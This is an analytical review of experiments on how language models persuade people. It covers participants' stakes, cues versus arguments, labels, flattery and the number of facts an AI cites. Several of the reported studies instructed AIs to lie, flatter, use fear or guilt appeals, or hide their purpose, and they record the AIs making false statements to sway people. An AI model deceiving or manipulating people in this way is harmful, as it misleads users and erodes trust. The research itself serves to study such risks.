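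### Unfamiliar topics can still matter

A topic can affect people greatly even if they have never thought about it. Rules on multifamily housing can determine whether an apartment block is built next door, and covenant marriage would matter to someone about to marry. One of Anthropic's claims was that governments should regulate emotional AI companions, a remote question for most people but not for someone who talks to one every night. In each of these studies, some participants may have had a stake that the researchers neither created nor measured.

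The proposals in *DeliberationBench* differ greatly in what participants have at stake. One would give every adult $1,000 a month, and another would pay public university tuition for students who could not otherwise afford it. A third would repeal a tax that applied only to estates worth at least $11 million. Hewitt and colleagues chose proposals because groups of citizens had already debated them in four large polls, not because they were harmless. This let them compare the influence of an AI with that of organised discussion. They left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

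A universal monthly payment worth $12,000 a year may not give people much of a stake if they think it will never happen. In the 1981 exam experiment, the students with a stake thought they had a moderate chance of facing the exam. Few Americans are likely to give the payment that much chance of happening, so the proposal may produce little issue involvement even though its effects would be large.

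Akbulut and colleagues likewise used real and consequential policies in part of their study of 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Americans considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some recipients of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work or study, or letting the police use live facial recognition. Indians considered a national minimum wage, employee status for gig workers, or cash payments in place of farm subsidies. The researchers randomly assigned the policies but not people's stakes in them, such as being on Medicaid or driving for a delivery app, so people with and without a stake probably also differed in knowledge and opinion strength.

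In another part of the study, participants chose whether to hear about sleep, digestion or inflammation, and then compared two supplements for that problem. One worked better but carried a higher risk of side effects. Nobody could have already had an opinion on either product, because the researchers had invented both, but people who slept badly could have cared which one to take. Akbulut and colleagues let participants choose the problem because they wanted them to be engaged.

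### Paying people to be right

Some experimenters create a stake with money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Schoenegger, Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave Americans a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether the Incas or the fictitious "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Some people took the quiz alone, while others discussed each question with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

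People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders, who could also win a bonus, raised and lowered accuracy by less.

Participants held firm opinions on some quiz questions and weak ones on others. If people either knew an answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, a score of 70.2% implies that they knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the other 60%. This is a rough estimate, because people can also half-remember an answer or be confidently wrong. Knowledge also varied widely between questions. On 12 of them, more than 90% of the people working alone answered correctly.

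Liu and colleagues describe the quiz as having higher stakes than earlier studies because it rewarded accuracy. Everyone received £5 for taking part, but of the 708 quiz-takers who had a persuader, only the 50 most accurate received another £10. A typical participant had about a 7% chance of winning this bonus, so it was worth about 71p on average, or 7p per question. Someone who expected to finish in the middle of the field had even less to gain from one more correct answer. Liu and colleagues also note that changing one's mind in the quiz was unlikely to have serious social consequences, and that low stakes can make people either easier or harder to persuade.

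Even a large prize would create a different kind of stake from the compulsory exam. A quiz-taker's payment depends on her answer, so she only wants the correct one, and it makes no difference to her whether the Incas had writing. The student's opinion doesn't change whether she has to sit the exam, but the exam itself would affect her, so she may want to reach a particular conclusion.

Payment for accuracy also changes what counts as a good argument. Areni and Lutz found that the strong and weak arguments for the exam differed mainly in how desirable the promised outcomes were. The answer to a quiz question doesn't promise any outcome, so a persuader can only make it seem more likely to be true. A quiz with generous prizes might be good for testing whether motivated people scrutinise evidence, but it could not show how they respond to a policy that might benefit or hurt them.

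In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance. One question was whether a simple index fund had outperformed the average actively managed fund over the past 20 years. For a participant with savings, the answer could matter long after the quiz. The researchers told everyone the correct answers at the end.

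### Money that comes after the conversation

Akbulut and colleagues used money to find out whether a change of opinion would also change behaviour. Participants first rated their opinion on a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side, while others read cards that favoured one side. In some conversations, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

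For the public policies, participants could afterwards sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. In the financial task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser, and invest a further bonus of $1 in their chosen mix of funds, which they were told might double the money or lose half of it. In the health task, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred, or ask to consult a health adviser.

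Compared with the cards, the AI made people more likely to sign a petition but not clearly more likely to donate. It made them more likely to invest the bonus but not more likely to ask for financial advice. It had no clear effect on either action in the health task. Measuring actions is a useful addition to opinion ratings, because a person can move a slider without much conviction.

These choices do not show how a stake affects persuasion, though, because people made them after giving their final opinions. In the financial task, participants learned about the extra dollar only once they could no longer change their choice of funds, so it could not have made them think harder during the conversation. In the exam and razor experiments, by contrast, people learned about their stake before they encountered any arguments.

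The financial and health tasks also show that people with weak prior opinions are not always easy to persuade. Both tasks used products that participants could not have heard of, but the AI had its largest advantage over the cards for the funds and its smallest for the supplements. When the researchers gave the model a goal without telling it to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences for a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it less engaging on health. They add that the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. If so, the cards explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

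### Where the studies fall

The table below groups these experiments by stake and prior opinion. It counts only what participants had at stake while the AI was trying to persuade them. Several experiments appear more than once because their questions or participants varied.

| | Weak prior opinion | Firm prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No stake | Emerging issues (Anthropic), for most readers. Obscure political topics (Fisher and colleagues), for most participants. Invented funds (Akbulut and colleagues). | The imaginary city budget (Fisher and colleagues), though views on exact shares were probably weak. Taxes on very large estates (Hewitt and colleagues), for people with settled views on tax. |
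| Some stake | Invented supplements (Akbulut and colleagues), for people with the complaint. Quiz questions that people could not answer (Liu and colleagues), with a small stake in being right. | National policies (Akbulut and colleagues) and benefit reforms (Hewitt and colleagues), for people who expected them to affect their lives and already had a view. |

Most of these placings are judgements about the typical participant, because the researchers mostly chose topics for opinion strength, or measured opinions and knowledge beforehand, and did not control issue involvement. No known AI experiment randomly assigns some people to be told that a policy will affect them and others to be told that it won't. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which used real British petitions, randomly varied the study bonus from £0.50 to £4. That changes the amount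 of money involved, but not whether a petition's subject affects the reader.

Reviews of the field also leave out what participants had at stake. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Results varied across the studies much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues describe the elaboration likelihood model and mention personal relevance, but they looked for causes of the variation in the AI model, the type of conversation and the subject area. They did not record participants' stakes or how firm their opinions were, so they could not test whether either explained the variation.

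Researchers could randomly assign a stake in the financial task by telling half of the participants before the conversation that they will be able to invest their own bonus in the funds, and telling the other half only afterwards. Both groups would start with no opinion of the invented funds, so a difference between the groups in how they responded to strong and weak arguments would be an effect of the stake. A dollar may be too little to have an effect, but researchers could offer more without exposing anyone to a real loss.

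## When people have no firm view, does an AI move them by arguments or by cues?

The classic experiments suggest that people with no stake in an issue and no firm opinion will respond more to cues than to arguments. To test whether this holds when an AI is the persuader, researchers have to change the cues while keeping the arguments the same, or remove the arguments and measure the remaining influence. Several recent experiments do one or the other, though some tested people who already had firm views.

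### An advisor that may be wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that have right answers but are hard for most people. One question is whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It falls, because the rock displaces more water in the canoe than on the bottom.) The researchers wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and tried them on 90 students. The students got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing, and their average confidence was 64%.

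In the main experiments, participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor", usually an AI. The researchers gave the AI an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. In some versions, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

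The table shows how many participants switched on the fifth question, according to the advisor's record on the first four:

| | Confidence beforehand | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: AI, answers revealed | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: AI, answers not revealed | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: AI, answers revealed | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
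| Experiment 3: AI, answers not revealed | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: bare hint, answers revealed | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: bare hint, answers not revealed | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: AI, answers revealed | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| Experiment 4: human, answers revealed | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

Only the first two experiments tested weakly held answers, because they used the question each participant was least confident about. The other two used questions participants felt confident about.

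The high switching rates in the first two experiments may partly reflect chance, because people who are unsure of an answer may change it for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues assumed that people with no confidence would switch half the time by chance and people who were certain would never switch. At the 23% confidence in Experiment 2, the chance rate is (1 − 0.23) / 2, or about 39%, which leaves roughly 50 of the 89 percentage points to the AI's influence. In Experiment 3, the chance rate was only about 3%.

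The advisor's record is a cue because it has no bearing on how canoes float, though it is also a fair reason to believe or doubt the advisor. In Experiment 1, the same AI with the same instructions persuaded 95% of people who had seen it get four questions right and 61% of those who had seen it get four wrong. The chance rate was 40%, so the bad record removed 34 of the 55 points by which the AI with the good record exceeded chance. Each group had only about 40 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

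Jones and colleagues expected a bad record to make people examine the AI's arguments more closely. If it had, true answers should have gained a larger advantage over false ones when the AI was untrustworthy. They found no sign of this, and on one of their two measures the advantage was smaller. People seem to have given less weight to whatever an untrustworthy AI told them. But people who know little about physics might be unable to tell a true explanation from a false one even if they read both carefully.

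In Experiment 2, participants got no feedback on the advisor's accuracy, and an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as easily as one that had been right four times. Trust also seems to start high. In Experiment 4, the AI changed the minds of 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record, compared with 50% for human advisors.

### What a bare hint can do

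Experiment 3 comes closest to separating the effect of an AI's arguments from the effect of its standing. Half of the 420 students talked to the AI as before. The others saw only a message that named an answer without giving reasons, described as a hint from an experimental AI assistant. On the fifth question, all the students had started with the correct answer, and the AI or the hint always supported the wrong one.

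Conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%. After we subtract the 3% chance rate, hints had a little over a third of the influence of conversations (14 points against 39). Measured by the average shift in confidence towards the wrong answer, they had about half (20 points against 39). So a cue with no argument was enough to make some people abandon a correct answer they had been 95% sure of.

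We can't attribute the other two-thirds to arguments, because a conversation also adds fluent prose, friendliness, replies to the participant's own points and many extra words, any of which might work as a cue. The hint's 14-point effect may also be different in a conversation, where people have arguments to think about too.

The bigger limitation is that every participant in this comparison felt sure of the answer. No group received bare hints on the questions people were least confident about. Kumkale and colleagues found that credible sources have their largest effects on people with no attitude and little knowledge, so a hint might account for more of the AI's influence on weakly held claims, but this experiment didn't test that.

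### Truth helped only against confident people

An AI that persuades by argument might be expected to be more persuasive when it is right. Jones and colleagues combined the questions from all four experiments on which the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its record. They estimated that true answers had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points among people who had been 90% confident. Higher confidence mainly reduced switching among people who were already right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted rate of switching fell from 82% to 60% among people with correct answers and from 83% to 77% among people with wrong ones.

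True hints were no more persuasive than false ones, but conversations persuaded more people when the AI argued for a true answer. Among participants who never learned the answers, hints on the first four questions persuaded 25% of those who disagreed when the hint was true and 32% when it was false. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. So people who felt sure of their answers seem to have responded to what the AI wrote, and not only to the fact that an AI had taken a side.

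Unsure people could have been judging the arguments rather than following cues, even though truth made no difference for them. Argument quality depends on how readers react, so it is not the same as truth. Someone who has never understood why things float could carefully study a false explanation of the canoe problem and find it convincing, which would make it a strong argument by Petty and Cacioppo's definition. The AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer and 7% of those in which it defended a right one. If its false statements sounded as good as its true ones, careful readers without much knowledge would accept both equally often.

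Some false positions were too hard even for the AI to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When assigned to argue for day 5, the AI conceded 54% of the time. Across all the questions, conceding cut its success with people who disagreed from 71% to 8%. Without the conversations in which it conceded, the overall advantage of true answers was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053), but the advantage still grew with people's confidence.

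Confidence also differs from involvement. A student can be 95% sure about the canoe and not care how the question turns out. Jones and colleagues paid nobody for correct answers, and nothing in the participants' lives depended on them. The study therefore compares weak and firm opinions among people who all have little or no stake in the question. It adds to what we know about opinion strength but doesn't test involvement, the main variable in the classic experiments.

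### Flattery and need for cognition

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the persuasive tactics in each conversation, after checking its labels against those of human coders. Flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to participants switching. With other tactics taken into account, the odds of switching were 1.83 times as high when flattery was used. For example, if 70% of people switched without flattery, about 81% would switch with it. Misleading statements also predicted switching, though human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Mathematical arguments, which bear on the merits, did not significantly predict switching.

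Flattery is a cue, because a compliment contains no information about canoes. But the researchers did not assign it at random, so the AI may have complimented people who were already changing their minds. When they looked only at the AI's opening message and controlled for what the participant had first written, flattery still predicted success. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions in the earlier experiments.

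Appeals to authority are closer to the expert source used in the classic experiments, and they were associated with failure to persuade. That association disappeared when the researchers controlled for the other tactics. An AI might well cite authorities mostly when it is already failing to persuade someone.

The first three experiments also measured susceptibility to persuasion with a questionnaire. Of its ten parts, need for cognition best predicted resistance. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it switched about 4 percentage points less often. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability did not reduce switching overall, although few participants rated themselves as advanced.

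People who enjoy thinking may have been less easily swayed by cues, or they may have examined the arguments and found more faults in them. Both explanations are consistent with the elaboration likelihood model, but it predicts that such people will resist only weak arguments. An overall drop of 4 points is therefore less informative than the comparison of strong and weak arguments that the replication debate is about.

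### The same arguments in a different tone

*Personalized to Persuade* did assign the AI assistant's friendliness at random. Its 407 British participants read about Harborview, a city that was considering a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, at the expense of other public services. Because the city was invented, participants could not have had a prior opinion about its budget. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, then talked to the assistant and answered again.

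The assistant drew on the same pre-written counterarguments in every version. In the warm versions, it opened by praising the participant's question and added emojis. In the personalized versions, it referred to the participant's job, studies or hobbies and used analogies from them. The table shows how far confidence in the experts fell, in points:

| | No personal references | Personal references |
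|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal references alone cut its effect by more than half. Adding both made it somewhat less persuasive than the plain version, but that difference could be due to chance. The interaction was significant (p = 0.017), but the researchers had not predicted this crossover, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much. It is safer to conclude that praise and personal references gave the assistant no detectable advantage. This is also a reason to be wary of the link Jones and colleagues found between flattery and success, although their AI adapted its compliments to the person and this one chose from three stock greetings.

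Personal references made each answer about 21 words longer, or about a fifth, which complicates the comparison because length can act as a cue. But the extra words gave no detectable advantage overall. The researchers suggest that the analogies diluted the counterarguments, since references to someone's hobby add nothing to the case against a flood budget. When they adjusted for length and ease of reading, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant. The interaction between the two remained, and length could not have caused it, because personal references added the same number of words in both tones.

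The decisions changed much more than the confidence ratings. Of the 291 people who had first approved the experts' budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so random switching explains little of the change. Neither warmth nor personal references made a detectable difference to the decisions. The researchers offer several possible reasons. One is that a wrong decision had no personal consequences, so uncertainty may have mattered little to participants. In earlier work, warmth had encouraged people to accept an AI's answers mainly when they were uncertain.

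This explanation fits poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people with nothing to lose will rely more on cues. The participants' response to expert advice also seems to favour arguments. They had an expert recommendation in front of them, the cue that swayed uninvolved students in 1981, yet more than half of those who had accepted it abandoned it after hearing counterarguments. But the assistant had the last word, nobody answered it on the experts' behalf, and some participants may regard an AI as a kind of expert. Since every version used the same counterarguments, the experiment cannot show whether better or worse ones would have changed the result.

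### Who people think they are hearing from

Another approach is to keep the message the same and change its stated author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans an AI-written message of about 100 words on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The researchers took the policies from Anthropic's set of less polarized claims, on which they expected participants to have weak prior attitudes.

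Support rose by 9.4 points out of 100 with the AI label, 10.7 with the human label and 9.4 with no label. After adjustment for people's starting views, the AI label raised support by 1.0 point less than the human label, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Prior knowledge of the topic did not significantly change how people responded to the labels.

Both labels named an expert, whereas the 1981 experiment compared a national commission with a high-school class, so this result may not show that source cues fail on the kind of claim where they should be strongest. The researchers had also told the AI to cite two expert sources and quote a specialist, so readers could find an authority to follow in every version. The message against geoengineering, for example, quoted a well-known climate scientist.

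The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes another experiment, in which participants judged the same arguments to be less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. But people can be moved by an argument they judge unpersuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested much firmer beliefs. Each of its 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held with at least 50% confidence, and an AI then argued against it. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI, and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Of those who expected an expert, 45%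 clearly took their partner for a human and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who had correctly guessed that it was an AI did not change the result.

Boissin and colleagues concluded that the AI persuaded people with facts and evidence, regardless of who people thought was supplying them. Their experiment did not include a source that people had reason to doubt, so it supports a narrower claim, that the AI was no more persuasive when people knew it was an AI than when they thought it was an expert.

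Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find an effect of the persuader's apparent identity, using conspiracy theories about COVID-19 that participants already believed. Relative to a control group, confidence in the theories fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to reduce confidence more. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference.

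The gap may be somewhat too large, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. People who doubt what a researcher tells them may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers did not remove equivalent people from the group with the AI label. They found few differences between those they excluded and those they kept, but could not check for general suspicion. They also suggest that the source mattered more here because health is personally relevant. The classic account predicts that the source matters less when an issue is personally relevant, although Kruglanski and Thompson also found that it can matter more to people with a stake in the issue.

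People may already know when they are talking to an AI, in which case a label adds nothing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) assigned 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. At least 98% of each group recognised it as an AI, with or without a label. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with one. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and an order to hide its purpose.

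The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, so information about its motives explains why its influence fell by roughly half. Participants' views were probably not very firm, because the researchers had picked policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. However, they didn't select directly for weak opinions.

This does not necessarily mean that a cue was behind half of the influence, because the warning may have worked partly by drawing attention to weaknesses in the arguments. People who had read the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads, and Priester and Petty found that distrust of a source can make people read more carefully. A milder warning had less effect in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). It described an AI as sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree. People trusted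 the AI slightly less, but the warning had little effect on how readily they followed its advice.

### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also restrict what the AI can argue without changing its identity. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Changes based on cues usually fade faster, so this persistence is some evidence that people had thought about the content.

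The same three researchers tested eight versions of the dialogue in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 participants, to find out which parts mattered. In one version, the AI argued without facts. The dialogue still reduced belief in most versions, but the reduction depended on the facts. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including Costello and Rand, cites the experiment as evidence that factual content is the main source of the effect.

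This is better evidence that arguments persuade people than any of the label experiments, because it changes the arguments themselves. An AI with no evidence to offer can still be fluent, polite and attentive, so it keeps most of its cues, and those cues were not enough. But removing the facts also removes the impression of a well-informed speaker with a great deal to say, which can itself be a cue. The participants also believed a conspiracy theory beforehand, so they had a view to defend and may have needed better reasons to change their minds than someone who had never thought about the subject.

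### How much each design can assign to cues

The table below compares the experiments with usable figures. The last column shows how much of the AI's influence depended on the cue or, for the hint, how much of that influence it could produce alone.

| Experiment | Prior opinion | Cue | Share of the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Weak (21% confident) | A known record of being right or wrong | About 60% (34 of 55 points) |
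| *Personalized to Persuade* | None | Warmth, personal references | None; each reduced it when used alone |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Weak | Human expert or expert AI | About 10% (1.0 of 10.7 points), possibly none |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Probably not firm | Knowledge of the AI's purpose | About 50% (6.8 of 13.1 points) |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Firm (95% confident) | An AI's answer without reasons | About 35% (14 of 39 points) |
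| Boissin and colleagues | Fairly firm (at least 50% confident) | Human expert or AI | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Existing belief | Ordinary human or AI | About 40% (5.9 of 13.8 points) |

The share of persuasion attributed to a cue depends on how different the researchers made its two versions. The largest shares come from experiments that gave people a reason to think the AI unreliable or dishonest. Changing its tone, or calling it an expert of one kind or another, had much less effect. When people trust an AI from the start, much of its influence may therefore come from that trust, even if no label or friendly greeting can increase it.

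For weakly held claims, the share of the effect attributed to cues ranges from zero to about 60%, and the rest can't be assumed to come from arguments. Researchers testing these claims did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, as Petty and colleagues did to detect the central route. A useful first step would be to give people a hint without any arguments on the questions they are least sure about. About 39% of people would switch by chance, and 89% switched after a conversation in Experiment 2. If nearly 89% switched after a hint alone, the AI's arguments would have added very little.

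## Do people respond to the content of an AI's facts or to their number?

In *Just the facts*, an ordinary dialogue lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points out of 100, and a dialogue without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8. Facts may make this difference by giving people good reasons to change their minds, or a long list of facts may impress people who never weigh them. These explanations are especially hard to tell apart for weakly held claims, because people who know little about a subject have trouble checking what an AI tells them.

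### More facts, more persuasion

The main evidence that the number of facts matters comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political positions with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect of a conversation is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

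The 707 positions covered subjects such as housing, immigration and public-sector pay. The researchers did not select them by how weakly people held their opinions. They chose the first ten partly for moderate public support, but a policy that half the country firmly supports and half firmly opposes would also meet that condition.

Each conversation used one of eight prompts, assigned at random. The basic prompt instructed the AI only to be as persuasive as possible. Others instructed it to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out the person's views before arguing. The information prompt, which instructed the AI to use lots of high-quality facts and evidence, moved opinions most, by 10.6 points. That was 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt. The prompts for moral appeals and for drawing people out moved opinions less than the basic prompt did.

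The researchers measured information density by having GPT-4o identify the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, 466,769 claims in total. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had given them extensive further training.

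These figures do not isolate the effect of the number of claims. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not claims, and the information prompt asked for good evidence as well as plenty of it. The correlation between prompts' claim counts and their persuasiveness is also uncertain, estimated at 0.76 with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.99.

One of the study's larger gains came with few extra claims. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the AI sent that one. Among open models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest presumably came from something else about the chosen replies, which could have been better arguments or better cues.

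Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Another model checked the claims against the web and rated 81% of them as more accurate than inaccurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. But the information prompt also raised that model's output from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. Participants therefore read roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 under the other prompts. Either the additional accurate claims or the additional inaccurate ones could have produced the extra persuasion.

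### Expert debaters and a slower AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the amount of information directly. The researchers matched participants with an AI or a human for a text conversation about one of ten British policies, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

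The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and professional canvassers. The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, and by limiting the AI to the debaters' typical length and speed. The debaters' claim counts below are calculated from the reported rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching.

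| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before reply | Claims per conversation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Limited AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | about 13.9 |

The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, making it as persuasive as the coached debaters. This is good evidence that length and speed gave the AI its advantage over experts. They explain much less of its total effect, since the limited AI kept roughly 70% of its influence with about a fifth as many words and a third as many claims. If the effect came from claims alone, the first 12 would have added about 0.8 points each and the next 25 only 0.17 each.

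The tie also shows that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their facts better, or relied more on reasons that a fact-checker would not count.

Even so, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of words did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect, with claims measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally. In the debater experiments, humans who made more claims were also more persuasive, although the AI researcher Jillian Fisher had called it an open question, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive.

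Participants also rated their partners on scales from 0 to 100. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points. This suggests that the limits mainly made the AI seem less informative. But people who take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case will also rate the arguments as strong, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether anyone weighed the arguments.

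The limits also gave participants fewer claims to examine and about a minute and a half between replies to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to argue back. Some of the 4.2 points could therefore come from people having less time to think. Limiting length in one group and speed in another would show how much.

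### Two explanations

The psychologist Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the 2025 results as good news. He thinks language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that people respond to the content of the facts. The other explanation is that people use the number of facts as a cue. Uninvolved students seem to have done this in 1984, when Petty and Cacioppo found them more persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three strong ones.

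The debater study lists both possibilities and says that its data can't decide between them. It also describes a version of the content explanation in which more claims make a person more likely to meet one that convinces them. If each claim had a 10% chance of doing so (an invented figure), 12 claims would convince 1 − 0.9¹² = 72% of people and 37 would convince 98%, so removing two-thirds of the claims would reduce the effect by only about a quarter. Diminishing returns therefore don't show that people were merely impressed by the quantity, though that could also produce them if a list of 12 facts already looks long.

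In the version of the 2025 study published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues cite the elaboration likelihood model among theories on which substantive information can be especially persuasive. That is true of the model's central route, but the model also treats the number of arguments as a possible cue. It fits either explanation, and the two make different predictions only in some situations:

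| | If people weigh the content | If people go by the number |
|---|---|---|
| False facts that sound plausible | Work as well as true ones for people who can't tell | Work as well as true ones |
| Irrelevant facts | Add nothing, and may weaken the case | Add about as much as relevant ones |
| People with a stake | Gain more from extra strong facts than others do | Respond less to extra facts than others do |
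| Weeks later | Much of the change remains | Most of the change has gone |

### False facts are a poor test

In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. These results are consistent with people merely counting claims, but may not be strong evidence of it.

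But people can't reject a falsehood they don't notice. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. People may weigh a false claim carefully and still accept it, as with the canoe problem that Jones and colleagues used.

The 2025 experiments included a more direct test, in which the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be chance. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants read much the same mixture of truth and error either way. The researchers also found no sign in any of their three experiments that inaccurate claims made an AI more persuasive, once they had allowed for the total number of claims. This means that replacing a true claim with a false one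 brought no advantage, though the false claims may still have had an effect.

A person can also weigh a fact and trust its source at the same time. The employee who is staying with her firm may carefully work out what lower pension fees would save her, but she still has to trust the memo's figure for the fees. The content of the fact persuades her, but whether she accepts it depends on the professor's signature.

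In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot's influence fell by roughly half when participants read its instructions, so they also seem to have taken its facts partly on trust. A high density of facts did not prevent this drop. The chatbot used a persuasion prompt from the 2025 study and made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the earlier work.

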